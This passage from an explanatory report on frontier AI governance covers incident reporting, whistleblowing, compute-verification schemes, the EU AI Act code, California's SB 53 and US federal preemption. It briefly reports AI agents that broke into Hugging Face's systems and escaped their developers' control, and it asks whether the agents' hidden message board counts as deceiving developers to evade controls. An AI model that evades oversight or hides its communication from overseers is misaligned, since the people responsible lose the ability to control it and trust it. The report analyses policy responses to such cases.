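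With details like those in the Shanghai hospital example, the portal's operators could have fixed the flaw and searched their own records for other intruders. OpenAI could have sent what it had and corrected it later, as companies often do after other data breaches. It might have wanted to finish its investigation first, because an early notice can be wrong, but waiting leaves the victim exposed, and the victim pays for much of the clean-up.

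Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how many such cases remain unreported. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged in a lawsuit that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control, ITPro reports. No court has tested this claim yet, and the 80 incidents may include minor ones. A bare count also makes the company that searches hardest for its own failures look worse. The number would mean more if companies had to log incidents in a common format with a severity scale.

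### Protection for staff who raise concerns

Employees can see things that no visiting evaluator would think to ask about, such as an ignored alarm or a test that somebody repeated until the model passed. They also take the largest personal risk, because those who speak publicly may lose their jobs, valuable shares and friends, and may be sued for breach of confidence.

Departing OpenAI employees once risked losing shares they had already earned if they didn't sign an agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this practice in May 2024, after it became public. The next month, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked all developers to give up such agreements and to let staff raise concerns with regulators and independent experts. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Meta had a reasonable whistleblowing policy but undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement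 agreement. It urged Z.ai, Alibaba, and DeepSeek to establish and publicise whistleblowing policies.

Internal channels, like the anonymous one at Anthropic, work when managers want to hear bad news, but an employee whose managers are the problem needs someone outside the company. Embedded evaluators could have filled this role, since they sit in the same building and understand the work. However, Head Topics reports that at OpenAI, Apollo must involve the company before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it and is not on the approved list. An employee who fears retaliation would be unwise to take that route. Even a protected disclosure achieves little unless the recipient can demand documents, which a regulator is much better placed to do than a non-profit.

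### How states could verify limits on training

If the United States and China agreed to ban training runs above a certain size, each would expect the other to cheat given the chance, and neither would let the other's evaluators work at its AI developers. Inspectors would need something they could measure without examining the model. Most proposals therefore start with computing power, because a very large run needs many specialised chips, a great deal of electricity, and weeks or months to complete.

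The size of a run is the number of calculations it takes. Suppose that a modern AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second during training. A limit of 10²⁶ calculations would then correspond to

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds,

or about 29 days on 100,000 chips. With 10,000 chips the same run would take 289 days. If inspectors know how many chips a country has and where they are, they can work out how long a forbidden run would take and visit often enough to catch it.

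Very few factories can make the most advanced chips, so their sales records are a good starting point for counting chips. Each chip could be listed in a register, and inspectors could visit a random sample to check whether the chips are where their owners claim. The count fails if many chips are never registered, which could happen with smuggled chips or chips from China's own factories.

A data centre with 100,000 chips may draw about 140 megawatts, as much as a small city, and needs large cooling equipment. Researchers can already find such sites in satellite images and estimate their capacity from the cooling equipment and building permits, but they can't see what the chips are doing. To find out, inspectors would have to enter the building or install devices that measure traffic between the chips, and owners would worry about spying.

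**Checking records of large runs.** In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this without handing over the model:

1. While a chip is training a model, it occasionally stores a short digital fingerprint of the model weights. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the fingerprint.
2. The developer keeps a record of the run, including the data, the code and saved versions of the model.
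3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read their fingerprints and ask the developer which run each one came from.
4. They repeat a short part of that run in a secure place and see whether it produces the same fingerprint.

Inspectors would need to check surprisingly few chips. If a fraction f of the registered chips took part in a hidden run, and inspectors checked n chips at random, their chance of finding at least one that took part would be 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. For a run that used 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance. A sample of 29 gives 25%, the minimum detection chance at which the two companies in the earlier example kept their promise. But the formula assumes that the fingerprints are genuine and that the hidden run uses registered chips, so these checks would miss a run on unregistered chips in a secret data centre.

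| Check | What people have demonstrated | What is still a design |
|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Export licences and manufacturers' sales records | A register that both states trust, including chips made in China |
| Inspecting data centres | Estimates of large sites from satellite images and permits | Rights of entry, and a reliable way to find small or hidden sites |
| Checking training records | Experiments on small models, and chips that can prove which software they started with | Tamper-proof fingerprints on tens of thousands of chips, checked without leaking secrets |

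International nuclear inspectors combine declarations, visits and satellite images, so the general approach has a long record. Uranium is easier to police than AI, though, because the minimum amount needed for a bomb does not shrink every year.

The computing power needed for a given level of AI capability shrinks as algorithms improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example of an ordinary year, after two years a developer could match a 10²⁶ run with a ninth of the calculations. This would take about 32 days on a cluster of 10,000 chips, which would draw about 14 megawatts instead of 140 and be much harder to find. To hold capability at the same level, the two states would have to lower the limit to a ninth. The limit would then cover many more companies and research centres, and inspectors would have many more sites to visit.

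Training after the pretraining stage weakens the measure further. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time producing attempts at tasks, and chips running these attempts look much like chips processing customers' requests. The developer can also spread the attempts over many sites, because they need far less communication between chips than pretraining does. A treaty that counted only pretraining would miss the training that teaches step-by-step reasoning, just as a perplexity limit would. If the treaty counted all computing instead, it would also restrict ordinary use, unless inspectors could distinguish that use from training.

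States could also test the finished models to catch what the chip counts miss. But each side would have to give the other's experts access to its most capable systems, or find a third party that both trust. OpenAI and Anthropic have found it hard to agree on such access even with American non-profits they chose themselves.

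## When promises become law

Unlike outside evaluators, a legislature can make a developer change course. Developers were already writing safety frameworks voluntarily, and the European Union and California both built on that practice by making it a legal duty.

### How the safety framework became a duty

Anthropic wrote its 2023 framework itself and could change it, and companies faced no penalty for breaking the Seoul promise to publish such frameworks. The EU's AI Act then required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and secure their models. Independent experts set out the details in a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. A developer that doesn't sign the code must comply with the Act in some other way.

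The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the code's rules for frameworks. For each main risk, a signatory sets measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It leaves a safety margin in case its tests miss something or its safeguards fail. It develops, releases or uses a model only if it has judged the risk acceptable.

The companies in Seoul promised much the same, but under the code the Commission's AI Office receives the unredacted framework and, normally, a report on each model by the time it is released. The developer still decides what is acceptable, but it must justify the decision to a regulator that can fine it. The developer also has less choice about which dangers to cover. The code's compulsory list includes cyberattacks, for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold, and harmful manipulation, which overlaps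 with the persuasion risks that OpenAI removed from its framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the chapter goes far beyond current industry practice.

California's SB 53, which the governor signed in September 2025, takes a lighter approach. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) notes that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry best practice, but not all reported consistently. Large developers must now publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how they set thresholds, use outside assessors and manage the risks of using models internally.

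SB 53 sets no threshold at which a developer must stop. A company breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, but it can change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore would not have prevented Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its promise to pause.

An earlier version of the law was stricter. The California State Assembly described a draft that required annual outside audits from 2030, which the final law does not require. According to the California Legislature's list of late changes, lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The final law protects employees who work on severe risks when they take concerns to the attorney general, but this protection does not cover the outside evaluators who now work inside developers.

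### The laws compared

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and later amendments brought it close to SB 53. MultiState (2025), which tracks state legislation, had suggested that similar laws in two large states would be harder for Washington to override. Illinois has its own frontier AI measure, SB 315.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
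| Who it covers | Developers that put general-purpose models on the EU market; the strictest duties normally apply above 10²⁵ training calculations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large developers, by similar limits |
| Main duties | Assess and reduce severe risks, test and secure models, report incidents | Publish and follow a framework, report on new models, report incidents | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents |
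| Deadline for incident reports | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | The European Commission, through the AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
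| State in December 2026 | Duties apply since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The Hugging Face break-in shows how much the definition of an incident matters. Under the EU code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, so a report would have been due by 25 July if the rule applied.

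SB 53 mostly requires reports only when someone has died or been injured, or when a catastrophe has done damage on a very large scale. The break-in caused no deaths, injuries or damage on that scale. The only other clause that might apply covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents' hidden message board qualifies.

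### Who signed the code, and how the EU enforces the Act

Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories to the code in August 2025. In September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Meta had refused to sign in 2025, complaining that the code went beyond the Act.

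The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, which it presents as a way to reduce paperwork and uncertainty (European Commission, 2025). But according to the code's own text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, following it is not conclusive evidence of obeying the Act.

So far, the AI Office has enforced these rules only by requesting information. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mills (2026) writes in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that the requests went out on 1 September to more than 30 recipients.

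On 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents they had had and which had happened in Europe. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing, and this was true of the Medicare breach.

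Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who say the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

### What a breach can cost

The two parts of the EU's maximum fine, €15 million and 3% of turnover, are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the fixed amount is higher.

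| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Fine as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million | 3% |

Suppose the largest of these companies could earn an extra €400 million by skipping a required risk assessment and releasing a model six weeks early. If it cares only about money, a maximum fine of €600 million will deter it only if it thinks the chance of paying the full amount is above two thirds. The European Commission can also impose a smaller fine. Its *Article 101* allows fines for negligent as well as intentional breaches, and for failing to supply requested information properly.

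California's maximum penalty of $1 million is tiny by comparison. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much about every 26 minutes. A breach could still hurt the company, since a lawsuit by the attorney general would attract attention and might expose internal documents.

The Commission's strongest power is probably over the models themselves. In September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that it could restrict, withdraw or even recall them in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A withdrawal would take away the extra sales that made the early release worthwhile, at least in Europe. To use this power well, the Commission needs staff who understand the models. The experts who led the work on the safety chapter recommended that the AI Office's safety unit have 100 people and offer better pay to attract them.

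### How far a law reaches

A law that covers all competitors removes much of a careful company's disadvantage in the race models, provided that the regulator catches and punishes breaches. It also binds companies that never agreed to it. Meta could decline to sign the code, but it must follow the Act while it offers its models in Europe.

The Act applies to any developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based, as the AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Companies often adopt European rules worldwide because running two systems costs more, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the "Brussels effect". This should work well for risk assessments, because a developer usually trains one model for all its customers. It works less well for limits on release, because a company can keep a model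 out of Europe and sell it everywhere else. A Chinese developer that sells only in China has no reason to comply.

It is less clear whether the AI Act applies to models that a company uses only internally. Its research exemptions might cover the research model behind most of the July break-in, but Bloomberg's sources think regulators could still treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The planned proceedings could settle the question.

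Politics may also limit the EU's reach. President Trump has accused it of using its technology laws to target American companies, so a large fine could lead to a trade dispute. California doesn't face that risk with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta because they all have their headquarters there, but its law faces a threat from the federal government, which is the main one.

### Federal law as a floor or a replacement

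Congress can override, or preempt, state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. A federal law could set minimum duties and leave stricter state laws in force, or it could replace state laws and prevent states from going further.

The technology industry has mostly asked for state AI laws to be replaced. In July 2025 the U.S. Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House also wrote to Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by the Republican Doug Fiefia, and the bill then died in that chamber.

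In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft compromise that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

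In July, the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a narrower bill for developers of models above 10²⁶ calculations. It would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of SB 53. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would replace this ban with a federal minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

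Matt Schruers, head of the trade group CCIA, argues that companies need one standard for all 50 states, and that differing rules cost small businesses the most. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes Fiefia's reply to the three-year freeze, "Three years is a lifetime in AI". CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion is extra tax revenue that depends on CCIA's own assumptions about faster AI adoption.

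The complaint about conflicting rules applies less to frontier developers than to other companies. CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, but SB 53 was the first aimed specifically at frontier safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework based on both SB 53 and the EU code, which suggests one document could satisfy both.

A federal floor has its own problem, because somebody has to decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose federal law required reports of all serious incidents within 15 days, and a state required them within three days but only when somebody was hurt. The state's rule would be faster but narrower, so Congress would have to specify whether courts should compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

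### Liability and regulation

Some people would rather let the courts deal with AI companies after harm occurs. Liability lets each company choose its own precautions, and it doesn't go out of date as quickly as a list of required tests. The economist Steven Shavell described the weaknesses of liability in 1984. A company may escape a lawsuit, and it cannot pay more than it owns.

For example, suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed adding punitive damages in smaller cases, so that companies pay in advance for risking catastrophes whose damage they could never afford to cover. Victims would still have to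 prove which model harmed them, which can be difficult. Hugging Face at first didn't know whose agents had broken into its systems.

Regulation can make lawsuits easier. SB 53 leaves other legal claims intact and requires developers to keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years, and those versions could serve as evidence. The business group Leadership Now Project wants liability rules together with compulsory incident reports and a government power to halt dangerous deployments. People still disagree about whether a company that followed the rules should be safe from lawsuits. Amodei thinks it should stay liable for carelessness. A safe harbour from lawsuits would give companies more certainty but remove their reason to do more than the rules require.

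### One document for the law, another for the company

SB 53 penalizes a company that breaks its own framework, so a cautious lawyer would advise putting as little as possible in the framework. This would fit Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's separate legal framework is weaker than its Responsible Scaling Policy.

The separation is defensible because companies might stop publishing ambitions if every ambition became enforceable. But a reader can easily mistake the voluntary document for the binding one. In both documents, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Lawmakers could narrow the gap between the two documents by specifying more of what the legal framework must contain, as the EU code does.

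### Small developers and large ones

California requires much less of smaller companies. A frontier model developer below the revenue limit must publish basic information about the model and report critical incidents, but it doesn't need a framework. The EU code also lets small companies file less detailed reports.

The EU's limit may still catch more companies than the 5 to 15 developers that the experts behind the safety chapter expected. They warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ calculations within a few years, and asked the Commission to raise the limit or use other measures. But a higher limit could miss dangerous models, because the computing power needed for one keeps falling. California's technology department must review the state's definitions every year from 2027.

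SB 53 mostly requires what the leading companies already did, so it adds little burden and lets them describe their existing practice as compliance with the law. Critics who fear that large companies will capture the rules usually expect a different danger, that the rules will be too heavy for newcomers.

### Congress after the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. The new Congress meets in January, and any bills not passed by then will lapse.

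Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would also expand incident reporting and add audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. In the Senate, Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create an AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A violation lasting a year could cost about $91 million, far more than California's maximum. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus that plans to help write bills.

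The Democrats still cannot pass a law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. He might accept a law that resembles the accord he signed, but his administration has asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which is hard to reconcile with a floor.

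States may act sooner. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and won attorney general's offices in five more states, including Texas. Fiefia, who won a seat in Utah's Senate, plans to bring his bill back in the coming session.
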